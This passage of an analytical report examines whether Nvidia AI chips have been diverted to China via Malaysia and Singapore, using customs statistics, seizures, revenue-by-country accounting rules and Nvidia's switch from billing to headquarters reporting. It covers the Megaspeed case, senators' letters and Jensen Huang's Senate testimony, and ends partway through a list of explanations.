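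The lack of a break is evidence against large open re-exports, but only weak evidence about hidden ones, because smugglers who misdeclare their goods don't apply for permits. Malaysian customs has found some hidden shipments. In June 2026 officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" and worth about $13 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (the headline is in Singapore dollars). In October they seized 30 more, worth $12.2 million and described in the paperwork as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Both consignments were in the airport's free trade zone on their way to another Asian country.

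If those servers had got through, Malaysia's trade statistics would probably not have shown them as imports or exports, because they were only in transit. The country that sent them might have recorded an export of components, either to Malaysia or to the next stop, which a search for servers under heading 8471 would have missed. The seizures linked to the same group come to just over $25 million across at least five cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That is under 1% of the GPU figure for April 2025 alone. Seizures include only the shipments that were caught, and nobody knows what fraction of all such shipments that is.

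The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that another machine reached China even after the permit rule. The GB300 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell chips, was sent to a Malaysian buyer as a sample in late 2025 and later found in a Shanghai data centre. Its Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, had the required export permits and a signed promise not to resell it to restricted destinations. The rack's value, around $3.4 million, was roughly 0.1% of one month's Malaysian imports from Taiwan. Gigabyte traced the rack by its serial number.

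In January 2026, Washington opened a legal route to China for the H200. Chips on that route must pass through the United States for testing and are subject to the 25% tariff. A legal supply should weaken the motive to smuggle H200s, so Malaysia's imports should have dropped if diversion had been driving them. Imports from Taiwan did fall below their year-earlier level in January, but in February they were RM3.4 billion above it, according to OEC's *Data Insights*. Capital goods imports were already down 12% on the year in December, according to Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* (2026). Because the dip began before the policy and was over by February, it isn't convincing as a response to it. The policy also opened no legal route for Blackwell chips, like those in the Shanghai rack.

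The legal route makes Chinese data harder to interpret. A Taiwanese-made H200 that reaches China through the United States creates the same positive gap between Taiwanese and Chinese trade records as one smuggled through Malaysia and declared honestly on arrival. From 2026 on, an analyst has to subtract American re-exports of these chips to China before treating any of that gap as suspicious.

The strongest test began only on 19 November 2026, when the new US licence requirements took effect. Nvidia then told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report carried in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Sources disagree about whether the halt is temporary.

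The latest Malaysian figures are for October, just before the new rule took effect. Imports rose 54% from a year earlier and re-exports rose 64%, according to RTTNews' *Malaysia Trade Surplus Grows Sharply In October* (2026). Exports to China rose 35% and those to the United States rose 108%, according to The Insider's *Экспорт Малайзии вырос на 61% и достиг рекордного уровня* (2026). Malaysia publishes its figures about three weeks after each month ends, so November's should appear around 20 December. They will include only twelve days under the new rule.

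A fall in Malaysia's server imports will not settle the argument, because a halt to shipments would reduce them whether the machines were for Johor, for rent to Chinese firms or for smugglers. Malaysia's exports would be more informative. If diverted servers made up a noticeable part of its exports to Hong Kong, those exports should weaken within a month or two of the halt, while exports of Malaysian-made chips continue. If the diversion instead moves to another country, Taiwan should export more servers to somewhere that the rule does not cover and that has few data centres, much as European goods began to flow to Kyrgyzstan.

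Malaysian re-exports of used AI servers could rise from February 2027 in a way that looks very much like smuggling but is lawful. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. An operator that fails to get one may find other customers, or may sell its servers abroad with the required permits.

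## What does a chipmaker's revenue by country measure?

A customs entry records goods crossing a border, but revenue records a sale, which can involve several countries. The buyer may have its head office in one country, pay from a second and want the goods in a third. Accounting rules let a company that publishes revenue by country choose which of these to use.

### What companies must disclose

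Companies that report under American rules follow ASC 280. Most other large economies use IFRS 8, which has almost identical requirements for reporting revenue by country. A company must report its revenue from outside customers for its home country and for all foreign countries combined. If revenue from one foreign country is material, meaning large enough to matter to an investor, the company must show that country separately. It must also state how it assigns revenue to countries, but neither standard prescribes a method.

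Neither standard defines "material" as a percentage. Many companies use 10% of revenue, which for Nvidia would have been $21.6 billion in the year to January 2026. A country can therefore receive billions of dollars' worth of chips without the chipmaker listing it separately.

The standards also don't require companies to break down each country's revenue by product. Nvidia publishes revenue by country and revenue by product, but nobody outside the company can tell from them how much of the figure for China came from AI chips and how much from graphics cards for games. The rules are meant to help investors judge a company's exposure to particular countries, and for that purpose the customer's nationality may matter more than where the chips are shipped.

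A company must also disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but it doesn't have to name the customer.

### Four ways to assign a sale

Companies mostly use one of four bases:

| Basis | Country that gets the revenue | What can change the country while the chips take the same route |
|---|---|---|
| Billing location | The customer's address on the invoice | The customer has a different subsidiary pay |
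| Headquarters | The direct customer's head office | The customer moves its head office, or has a server maker buy the chips |
| Ship-to location | Where the seller delivers the goods | Nothing, but the goods may travel on after delivery |
| Selling subsidiary | The chipmaker's own company that made the sale | The chipmaker reorganises its subsidiaries |

The last of these depends on the seller's location rather than the buyer's. In the Malaysian order described earlier, an American cloud company had the bill sent to Singapore and the boards delivered in Taiwan. If the chipmaker had made the sale through a Dutch subsidiary, this basis would put the $70 million under the Netherlands, even though neither the goods nor the customer had ever been there. Sales through a single subsidiary can be very large. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Q3 Sales Hit $115.8B as Huang Scandal Triggers US Chip Policy* puts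 one year's sales by Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary at more than $100 billion.

### Goods that never enter the country

A company can buy goods from a second country and sell them to a third without bringing them into its own. Economists call this *merchanting*. The Singapore trader described earlier did this by buying servers in Taiwan for $100 million, selling them to a Malaysian buyer for $115 million, and having them flown directly to the buyer. Singapore's customs statistics don't include the servers, because they never crossed Singapore's border.

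The trade does appear in the balance of payments, a country's account of its transactions with the rest of the world. Under the sixth edition of the International Monetary Fund's manual, Singapore's statisticians record the purchase as a negative export of $100 million and the sale as a positive export of $115 million. The servers add nothing to Singapore's customs figures, a net $15 million to exports in its balance of payments and $115 million to the trader's revenue.

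Billing through Singapore can produce the same mismatch without merchanting. A cloud company's Singapore subsidiary might buy servers and run them in Malaysia without reselling them. A front company that planned to send the servers on to China could also leave large revenue and no imports in Singapore, so we can't tell from the mismatch which of the three explains it.

### The same revenue on two bases

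Nvidia's fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, is a rare case in which the public can compare two bases for the same sales. The company's annual report for that year assigned its $130.5 billion of revenue by billing location. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026 Nvidia switched to customers' headquarters and recalculated the earlier years. Nvidia (2026) gave as its reason that the new basis better represents where its revenue comes from. In billions of dollars:

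| Country | By billing location | By headquarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
| China (including Hong Kong) | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Singapore and all others | 31.6 | 4.4 | −27.2 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 0 |

On the billing basis, Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion of the last line and other countries for $7.9 billion. The headquarters table has no line for Singapore, so customers with head offices there are included in the $4.4 billion. Even if that whole amount was billed in Singapore, at least $19.3 billion of the Singapore billing came from companies headquartered in the United States, Taiwan or China. The two tables don't show how it divides among the three.

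China's figure rose by $7.9 billion, but this is a net change. Let x be revenue from Chinese-headquartered customers billed outside China, and y revenue from foreign-headquartered customers billed in China, such as a Taiwanese manufacturer's factory in Shenzhen. Then

x − y = 25.0 − 17.1 = 7.9

If no foreign company was billed in China, y is zero and Chinese companies were billed $7.9 billion abroad. If foreign companies were billed $5 billion in China, Chinese companies were billed $12.9 billion abroad. The tables alone are consistent with any amount from $7.9 billion to $25.0 billion.

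The change was much smaller a year earlier. Nvidia first put its fiscal 2024 revenue from China at $10.3 billion by billing location, and later at $12.3 billion by headquarters, a difference of $2.0 billion. The difference roughly quadrupled the next year, while Nvidia's total revenue roughly doubled. Evidently, Chinese companies were having more of their purchases billed abroad, or foreign companies were having less billed in China.

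Much of this could be lawful. A Chinese internet company with a subsidiary in Singapore can be billed there, just as an American one can. The H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, needed no licence until April 2025, after the fiscal year had ended. The figures also include gaming products, and Chinese board makers that sell graphics cards worldwide may have their purchases billed wherever is convenient. Lenovo, which has its registered office in Hong Kong and sells servers in many countries, may also contribute. If Nvidia counts Lenovo as Chinese, the accelerators in a server that Lenovo builds for a German bank count as Chinese revenue.

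The change is also of little use for detecting smuggling, because Nvidia can assign a customer to China only if it knows the customer is Chinese. Since October 2023, American rules have required a licence to sell the most advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the goods are delivered. A buyer evading this rule would conceal its Chinese owner, and Nvidia would then record the sale under whatever country the buyer claimed. A Chinese company that bought its servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer wouldn't appear under China either, because Nvidia's direct customer would be the manufacturer.

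Neither basis shows where the chips are. A $100 million sale listed under Singapore in one table and under China in the other could be of H20s running in Beijing, servers in Johor or graphics cards in a shop in Warsaw.

### Chinese revenue without H200s

The headquarters figures since then show how little the Chinese line reveals about AI chips in China. The table combines Nvidia's annual figures with those in Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to April and in the next quarterly filing, by Nvidia (2026), in billions of dollars:

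| Headquarters of direct customer | Year to 25 January 2026 | Quarter to 26 April 2026 | Quarter to 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 149.6 | 63.8 | 60.1 |
| Taiwan | 42.3 | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| China (including Hong Kong) | 19.7 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Other | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 215.9 | 81.6 | 96.2 |

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese-headquartered customers was $4.55 billion in the quarter to April, down from $9.7 billion a year earlier. Most of the fall seems to come from the loss of the H20. In the earlier quarter, Nvidia shipped $4.6 billion of data-centre products of the Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and the H200, to China. In the later quarter it shipped none. The American government had by then licensed small sales of the H200 to China, but Nvidia had earned nothing from them. If all the earlier Hopper shipments went to Chinese-headquartered customers, Nvidia's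 other revenue from those customers was about $5.1 billion that quarter, not far from the $4.55 billion a year later.

In the following quarter, Chinese revenue rose to $7.9 billion. Nvidia shipped some Hopper products to China that quarter, but they made up less than 1% of its $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Gaming can't explain the rest. Nvidia's Edge Computing category, which covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots and cars, earned $7.2 billion worldwide, less than the Chinese revenue. Even if half of the Edge Computing revenue came from Chinese-headquartered companies, subtracting that half and the Hopper shipments from the Chinese revenue would leave about $3.4 billion.

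That remainder would be data-centre products. They could include networking equipment, chips that Lenovo built into servers for other countries, and hardware for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. These possibilities have very different implications for export controls, and Nvidia's published figures don't separate them. Chinese revenue roughly doubled from about $6.0 billion in the six months to January 2026 (full-year fiscal 2026 revenue minus the first half) to $12.4 billion in the next six months, with hardly any licensed H200 sales.

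Those sales then grew briefly. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments and expects no revenue from data-centre processors in China in the current quarter. Its revenue from Chinese-headquartered customers could still be billions of dollars, because the forecast covers only data-centre processors sold to China, while the country table covers all products and assigns revenue by the location of the customer's head office.

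Nvidia's figures are also harder to compare with customs data because its quarters end on the last Sunday of January, April, July and October, not at the end of a calendar month. Nvidia says the current quarter will last 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. The extra week would raise revenue by nearly 8% even if weekly sales stayed the same.

### American chips under Taiwan's name

Many of Nvidia's direct customers are Taiwanese companies that build servers for other companies. In a footnote to its annual table, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers in fiscal 2026 was for end customers based in the United States and Europe. The estimate suggests that most of this revenue does not reflect demand from Taiwan, but it doesn't show where the end customers use the chips.

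Nvidia doesn't publish how much of the $42.3 billion was data-centre revenue, but it must be less than the total, because Taiwanese companies also buy chips for gaming cards. The 24% of data-centre revenue that was for end customers outside the United States and Europe was therefore at most $10.2 billion, which is 24% of the full $42.3 billion. Those customers might be in Taiwan itself, Japan, the Gulf states, Southeast Asia or China.

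The 76% figure doesn't show where the hardware is either, because a cloud company based in the United States may have servers in Johor. The figure is also Nvidia's own estimate. Nvidia says it estimates revenue from indirect customers, those who buy through its direct customers, using purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. A buyer that gave a server maker a false identity could also mislead Nvidia.

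Revenue listed under Taiwan can change abruptly when customers change how they buy. It more than doubled between the quarters ending in April and July 2026, from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, while revenue listed under the United States fell by 6%. The figures for large customers suggest that demand had not moved from America to Asia.

In the quarter to April, three direct customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of Nvidia's revenue. The smallest spent about $13 billion. That is more than all Taiwanese customers spent together and far more than Chinese or other foreign customers did, so all three must have been American. In the next quarter, only one direct customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, at 16%, or about $15 billion. It must have been one of the same three, because no other customer would fit Nvidia's half-year percentages. The other two each spent less than $9.6 billion,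 and together they cut their direct purchases by at least $10 billion.

Meanwhile, revenue from what Nvidia calls hyperscale customers, the large public clouds and consumer internet companies, rose by 13%. Nvidia counts this revenue by the kind of company the hardware is for, so two American companies most likely began to buy more of their chips through Taiwanese server makers. Nvidia doesn't name the companies, and other Taiwanese orders may have grown as well. But a change in who places the order can evidently move billions of dollars from one country to another in this table.

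In the quarter to October three direct customers were again above 10%, at 14%, 11% and 11% of revenue, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026).

### How other companies assign revenue

Nvidia's competitors and customers assign revenue to countries in different ways, so an analyst can't simply add up "revenue from China" across the industry. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, used the customer's billing location in its annual report for 2024. Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips for large technology companies, mainly used the place of shipment or delivery that the customer specified in its report for fiscal 2024.

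Legal title to most of Broadcom's products passes to the customer in Penang, Malaysia. If Broadcom had assigned revenue to the place where title passes, Malaysia would have appeared to be one of the world's largest chip markets.

Supermicro and Dell mainly sell complete servers. Supermicro's report for the year to June 2025 assigned foreign sales to the country or region to which it shipped the products. Dell's report for the year to January 2025 used the location of the customer, which could mean several things. It divided revenue only between the United States and all foreign countries combined. The accounting rules allowed this grouping because no foreign country had passed 10% of Dell's revenue. Dell could therefore have sold several billion dollars' worth of AI servers in Malaysia or Singapore without either country appearing in its revenue table.

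| Company | Basis | What it mainly delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Direct customer's headquarters | Chips, boards and racks |
| AMD | Billing location | Chips and boards |
| Broadcom | Shipment or delivery location | Chips and networking parts |
| Supermicro | Ship-to location | Complete servers |
| Dell | Customer's location | Complete servers |

Broadcom's and Supermicro's figures come closest to showing where products are physically delivered, and Supermicro's are more useful for finding AI hardware. Broadcom often delivers to a contract manufacturer, so its figures may show the location of the factory that will put the chip into a machine. Supermicro delivers the machine, which has fewer stops left before the data centre. In the Malaysian order, a chipmaker using Broadcom's basis would report the boards under Taiwan, while a server maker using Supermicro's basis would report the finished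 servers under Malaysia.

Supermicro's published table groups most foreign sales into regions such as Asia and Europe, so it is too coarse to compare with Malaysian customs data. The company must have figures for each country, since it needs a delivery address for every server it ships. But even those figures would show only where each server was first delivered.

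## What did Nvidia's Singapore revenue show?

Singapore has about six million people, yet by mid-2025 it was Nvidia's second-largest market by billing location. Some people took this as a sign of smuggling to China, while Nvidia said that customers had their invoices sent there. Nvidia stopped listing Singapore separately in its accounts in November 2025, and a year later senators were asking its chief executive why.

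### How the figure grew

In the quarter to October 2023, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $2.7 billion, or 15% of its revenue. This was nearly five times the figure for a year earlier, while Nvidia's total revenue had tripled. CNBC asked analysts to explain the increase, and the Greek news site Insider reported their answers. One at Maybank Securities suggested that Singapore's many data centres were buying the chips, or that factories there were building them into other products for export. A former executive of two Singaporean state investment funds also suggested that data centres were the reason.

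Both explanations assume that the chips went to Singapore. But Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek GPU smuggling probe shows Nvidia's Singapore GPU sales are 28%* quotes a filing in which Nvidia told investors that most of the products went elsewhere and that shipments to Singapore were "insignificant".

Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore rose from $6.8 billion in fiscal 2024 to $23.7 billion in fiscal 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'*. It grew 247%, compared with 114% for Nvidia's total revenue, and reached 18% of that total.

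The figure drew much more suspicion in January 2025, when news outlets reported that the United States was investigating whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through countries such as Singapore. In February, Singapore's trade ministry responded by citing Nvidia's statement that many customers used their Singapore entities to buy chips for products "destined for the US and other Western countries", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO probe and Singapore ties*. A minister, Tan See Leng, added that physical deliveries to Singapore were worth less than 1% of Nvidia's total revenue.

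The ministry's reply is weaker evidence than it may seem, because its information about destinations came from Nvidia. Tan referred to "our checks" when he said that billing was separate from shipping, but Tom's Hardware does not report what the checks were. The 28% in the Tom's Hardware headline is also doubtful, since Nvidia's annual report gave 18% for the year.

In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia billed $10.2 billion to customers in Singapore, or 22% of its revenue. That was 81% more than a year earlier, according to *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* (Rogelberg, 2026). With its next quarterly results, on 19 November 2025, Nvidia began reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters and stopped reporting Singapore separately.

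### The letter, the hearing and the SEC

The change became a political issue a year later because of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had been one of Nvidia's largest Asian customers. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed sent Nvidia chips to China. The company denies doing so.

That month several outlets also reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices company disclosures, was investigating Nvidia's accounting. Two unnamed people confirmed the inquiry to Reuters, but Reuters could not establish when it began or which accounts it concerns, according to its report in The Korea Times, *Nvidia's accounting is focus of US SEC investigation, sources say* (2026). Business Today's *US SEC launches probe into potential accounting issues at Nvidia* says the SEC is examining whether disclosures to investors, particularly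 those tied to Asia, were misleading. The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*.

It isn't publicly known whether the SEC is looking at the Singapore change. IBTimes UK's *Why the US Securities and Exchange Commission Is Investigating NVIDIA's Accounting Practices* (2026) points to another investor concern, Nvidia's financing of companies that buy its chips. Accounting rules allow companies to report revenue by either billing location or customer headquarters, so the switch alone would be weak grounds for a case. The SEC would more plausibly ask whether Nvidia misled investors about its reasons for switching.

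On 2 December 2026, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrats on the Finance and Banking committees, wrote to Huang. In the letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they asked why Nvidia changed its reporting and whether Megaspeed was a factor. They also asked Nvidia for its revenue from Megaspeed by product, a list of its Singapore customers with the revenue from each, and the destinations of the products it billed to Singapore in fiscal 2025. They requested answers by 14 December.

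In their letter, the senators ask for the chips' destinations by country "after being transshipped through Singapore". Nvidia says most of the chips were never in Singapore, so a reply that took this wording literally could cover only the few that were.

The senators also ask about Nvidia's tax filings, which include a report to the American tax authorities of its revenue, profit and tax in each country where it does business. That report could show how much Nvidia earns through Singapore, but not where the chips go.

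Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee the next day (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked for a complete accounting of Nvidia's revenue from Southeast Asia and of the chips it had sold or shipped there. Huang agreed to provide it, according to the Indian news agency IANS.

Senators also put the 22% figure to Huang, who answered, "It has never been 22 percent." But Nvidia's filing for the quarter, on the basis the company used at the time, attributed $10.156 billion of its $46.7 billion in revenue to Singapore, or 22%. Huang seems to have meant that Singapore accounts for less of the demand for Nvidia's products, and revenue figures by customer headquarters support that. In the six months to July 2025, all customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China brought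 in $2.0 billion, or 2.2% of revenue.

Huang's explanation for the change is harder to defend, because the new table doesn't show where chips go. He told the committee that it was more helpful for shareholders to understand "where our chips were being shipped to" than where customers had their billing entities. But in the first filing to use the new basis, Nvidia warned that the shipping location "may be different from our customers' headquarters location".

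John Reed Stark, a former SEC lawyer, made the same objection in EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026). He also said the rules permit the new method and that Nvidia had consistently described Singapore as a billing location since 2024.

The new note has less information about shipping than the old ones. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025 gave an upper bound for shipments to Singapore. The new note repeats that products almost always went somewhere other than the billing location, but it has no shipment figure for any country.

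### Billed, shipped and sold

Much of the confusion comes from three different measures that all have "Singapore" in the name:

| What the figure counts | Period | $ billion | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales billed to customers in Singapore | Year to 26 January 2025 | 23.7 | 18% |
| Products that Nvidia shipped to Singapore | Year to 26 January 2025 | Under 2.6 | Under 2% |
| Sales billed to customers in Singapore | Quarter to 27 July 2025 | 10.2 | 22% |
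| Sales by Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary to outside customers | Year to 25 January 2026 | 104.2 | 48% |

In the passage that the senators quote, Nvidia gives the "under 2%" in the second line as a share of its total revenue for the year. Nvidia's *Segment Information* puts that total at $130.5 billion, so the shipments were worth at most about $2.6 billion. People often mistakenly take the 2% as a share of the amount billed to Singapore, which gives $473 million. At $30,000 for an H200 board, $2.6 billion would buy about 87,000 boards and $473 million about 16,000. The true figure may be well below $2.6 billion. If Tan's "less than 1%" covers the same year, the shipments were worth under $1.3 billion.

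The ceiling also applies only to Nvidia's own deliveries, so Singapore could have received more Nvidia hardware inside servers that other companies built elsewhere. This matters because Singapore's fraud cases concern servers. Its police say they charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026 with defrauding server suppliers, which come one step after Nvidia in the supply chain.

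The last line of the table comes from the accounts of Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary, which reported revenue of $117.8 billion in the year to January 2026. Of that, $13.6 billion came from another Nvidia company. Nvidia's group accounts leave out sales between its own companies, so only the remaining $104.2 billion is comparable with the group's revenue of $215.9 billion.

This is almost certainly the source of reports in November 2026 that Singapore sales had reached "almost half" of Nvidia's revenue. The senators cite a Financial Times article with $104 billion in its headline. Later reports presented the share alongside the discontinued billing figure, which made it look as if Nvidia had stopped reporting a market just as it grew from 22% of revenue to nearly 50%.

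But the subsidiary's figure is based on where the seller is, so it includes sales billed to customers anywhere. If sales billed to Singapore had stayed at their first-half share of 21% all year, they would have totaled about $45 billion, less than half of the subsidiary's sales. The old table never included the subsidiary's sales, so removing a line from it could not have hidden them.

Earlier, in 2025, kakashiii111 noticed that Nvidia listed the Singapore subsidiary as one of only three significant subsidiaries, and wondered why, since he knew of no special research or operations there. Nvidia probably listed it because it sells on this scale.

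### Why did Nvidia drop the line?

The critics' case rests on timing. The dates below come from the senators' letter, Nvidia's accounts and The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The US Commerce Department asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list |
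| August 2025 | Nvidia reports that Singapore billing has reached 22% of revenue |
| 7 October 2025 | Nvidia says it has found no reason to believe that Megaspeed diverted products |
| 9 October 2025 | The New York Times reports the American investigation |
| 19 November 2025 | Nvidia drops Singapore from its country table |

Nvidia had reported Singapore revenue separately for at least two years, and stopped six weeks after the investigation of its Singaporean customer Megaspeed became public. It also recalculated the earlier years, which removed Singapore from them too. In a statement on 7 October, Nvidia said that the American government had not asked it to restrict Megaspeed, but did not mention that it had already restricted the company on its own initiative. That omission is some reason to distrust an explanation that Nvidia gave the following month.

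Nvidia dropped the Singapore line from its reporting five months after it blocked Megaspeed in June 2025, so the timing is less damning than some accounts suggest. Scott told the hearing that both happened in June, and Rogelberg also puts them at around the same time. In August, between the two events, Nvidia reported record Singapore billing of $10.2 billion for a single quarter. If it had wanted to hide the line because investigators had asked for its records, it would probably have dropped it then.

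The press reports of October 2025 fit the timing better, but Nvidia could also have had an innocent motive. Journalists and politicians had been misreading the Singapore figure since 2023, and another round of smuggling stories gave Nvidia a good reason to stop publishing a number it considered misleading. Shiva Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, told Rogelberg that correlation is not causation and that public information can't settle why Nvidia made the change. Internal emails, which the SEC can demand, might settle it.

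Nvidia's defence is that customers use Singapore for central invoicing, which Huang attributed to the country's tax treaties. The recalculated figures support the claim about invoicing. In the first half of fiscal 2026, Nvidia billed about $19 billion to Singapore, or 21% of its revenue. As in fiscal 2025, most of this (at least $17 billion) came from companies based in the United States, Taiwan or China.

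Most of Nvidia's Singapore revenue seems to have come from American companies. Counting revenue by customers' headquarters instead of billing location moved roughly $14 billion to the United States in those six months, which cut the share from outside the country from 51% to about 35%. A shift like this is what we would expect if American companies were having much of their hardware billed in Singapore. But the figures are Nvidia's own, and an American company in this table may be a server maker that sells to customers anywhere.

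Besides removing Singapore from the figures, the change made Nvidia look much less dependent on foreign customers, which the company might have welcomed. The share of revenue from outside the United States fell from 50% in the July filing to 31% in the October one, although part of that fall was a real change in sales.

### What does the 99% cover?

Nvidia gave its most specific defence in its filing for the quarter to July 2025, where it said that over 99% of controlled data-centre compute revenue billed to Singapore, in both the quarter and the half-year, "was for orders from U.S.-based customers". Even if all $19 billion of Singapore billing had been for such products, less than $190 million would have come from customers based elsewhere.

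*Controlled* here means products that meet the technical description in two American export control categories, 3A090.a and 4A090.a, which cover the most powerful AI chips and the computers that contain them. The statement doesn't cover networking equipment or most gaming cards. Zuhair notes in *NVIDIA's Singapore Revenue Hits Record High, Now Second to the U.S* that makers of gaming cards account for part of Nvidia's Singapore revenue. The statement probably doesn't cover the H20 either, because that chip needed no licence for China until April 2025. Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the July quarter. If it had billed that sale to Singapore, the 99% figure would probably not have included it.

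The statement gives the customer's location but not its name. It also doesn't make clear whether Nvidia means its direct customers or the companies that buy through them. Orders normally come from direct customers. If Nvidia means direct customers, an American server maker's order for boards through its Singapore office counts towards the 99%, even if the server maker has already agreed to sell the finished machines to a company in Malaysia.

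The statement doesn't identify the end user or the destination. Suppose a US-based server maker orders $100 million of boards, which are billed to its Singapore subsidiary and delivered to a factory in Taiwan. The server maker uses them to build servers and sells these to a Singaporean cloud company, which installs them in Johor, Malaysia, and rents them to a firm in China. Nvidia's statement would still be true even if the cloud company then smuggled the servers to Shenzhen.

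"U.S.-based" could also include companies with close foreign ties. IBTimes UK reports that Megaspeed's internal records, which Reuters reviewed, list purchases from Aivres Systems, an American server supplier with ownership links to the Chinese server maker Inspur. Nvidia could reasonably call Aivres a US-based customer. It is unknown whether Aivres had any chips billed in Singapore.

In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress, the company's finance chief at the time, made the claim sound broader by saying that over 99% of data-centre compute revenue billed to Singapore "was for US-based customers". Leaving out the filing's word "controlled" extends the claim to weaker chips, and leaving out "orders from" makes the Americans sound more like the final users. The filing is the better source because companies word filings more carefully than speeches.

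Zuhair concluded from the statement that AI chips could not be heading from Singapore to China. The statement can't support that conclusion, and it covers only six months. For fiscal 2025, when Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to Singapore, investors have the shipment ceiling and the general explanation about invoicing.

Still, the statement is useful evidence against the claim that Chinese front companies in Singapore were ordering billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips from Nvidia in their own names. If they did so in the first half of fiscal 2026, Nvidia either made a false statement in an SEC filing or counted the front companies as American. Huang told the Senate he believed smuggling was happening, but through "our customer's customer's customer", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Such resales would not appear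 in Nvidia's country table under either method.

### Do the shipments match the billing?

If Nvidia won't say where the chips billed to Singapore went, trade data might show it. kakashiii111's figure of over $8 billion for Taiwan's GPU shipments to Southeast Asia is close to Nvidia's Singapore billing for a single quarter, which was about $9 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $10.2 billion in the three months to July. These could be the same chips, which would mean they went to Malaysia and its neighbours rather than to the United States, but the similar totals don't prove it.

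Two similar totals can't show this. Suppose that Nvidia sells $45 billion of products in a quarter, bills $10 billion of them to Singapore and delivers $10 billion to Southeast Asia. Both columns below fit those totals:

| Sales | All the same chips, $ billion | No chips in common, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Billed to Singapore, delivered to Southeast Asia | 10 | 0 |
| Billed to Singapore, delivered elsewhere | 0 | 10 |
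| Billed elsewhere, delivered to Southeast Asia | 0 | 10 |
| Billed elsewhere, delivered elsewhere | 35 | 25 |
| Total | 45 | 45 |

In the second column, American cloud companies use their Singapore offices to buy chips for data centres in America, while Taiwanese server makers, billed in Taiwan, supply all the machines that go to Southeast Asia. An analyst would need the billing address and destination of each sale to tell which column is correct.

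The totals don't really match anyway. Taiwan's customs figures often cover complete servers. If boards make up 70% of a server's price, as in the Malaysian order described earlier, $8 billion of servers contains $5.6 billion of Nvidia's products. Singapore billing also includes gaming and networking products. kakashiii111 did not state the period or the customs codes, so the figure may not cover the same three months.

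A match between Singapore billing and shipments to the region over ten quarters would be only slightly better evidence than a match in one, because the AI boom pushes both figures up. An analyst would learn more from a quarter in which Singapore billing fell sharply but shipments did not. Since November 2025, Nvidia has not published the figure needed to look for such a quarter. Even a perfect match would be consistent with lawful trade, because American cloud companies also buy chips for data centres in Malaysia.

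### Where are Megaspeed's purchases?

Purchases by one customer, Megaspeed, provide a check on Nvidia's headquarters figures. According to the senators, Megaspeed acquired nearly $12 billion of advanced AI chips from Nvidia between March 2024 and June 2025. Megaspeed is based in Singapore, so direct sales to it should be in the "other" line of the headquarters table. That line was $4.4 billion in fiscal 2025 and $4.3 billion in fiscal 2026, about $8.7 billion in total.

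The mismatch is larger than this, because fiscal 2026 continued for seven months after June 2025. Nvidia's quarterly figures allow an earlier cut-off. "Other" revenue was $3.1 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, including $1.1 billion in the third quarter, so it was $2.0 billion in the six months to 27 July 2025. Adding fiscal 2025 gives $6.4 billion for a period that covers all the reported purchases.

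So even if Nvidia had sold nothing to companies in Japan, Germany, India or anywhere else in "other", at least $5.6 billion of the $12 billion would be missing from the line. There are three possible reasons:

- Megaspeed bought most of its chips through server makers or distributors, and Nvidia recorded the sales under those companies' headquarters.
- Nvidia sold to Megaspeed directly but did not class it as Singaporean.
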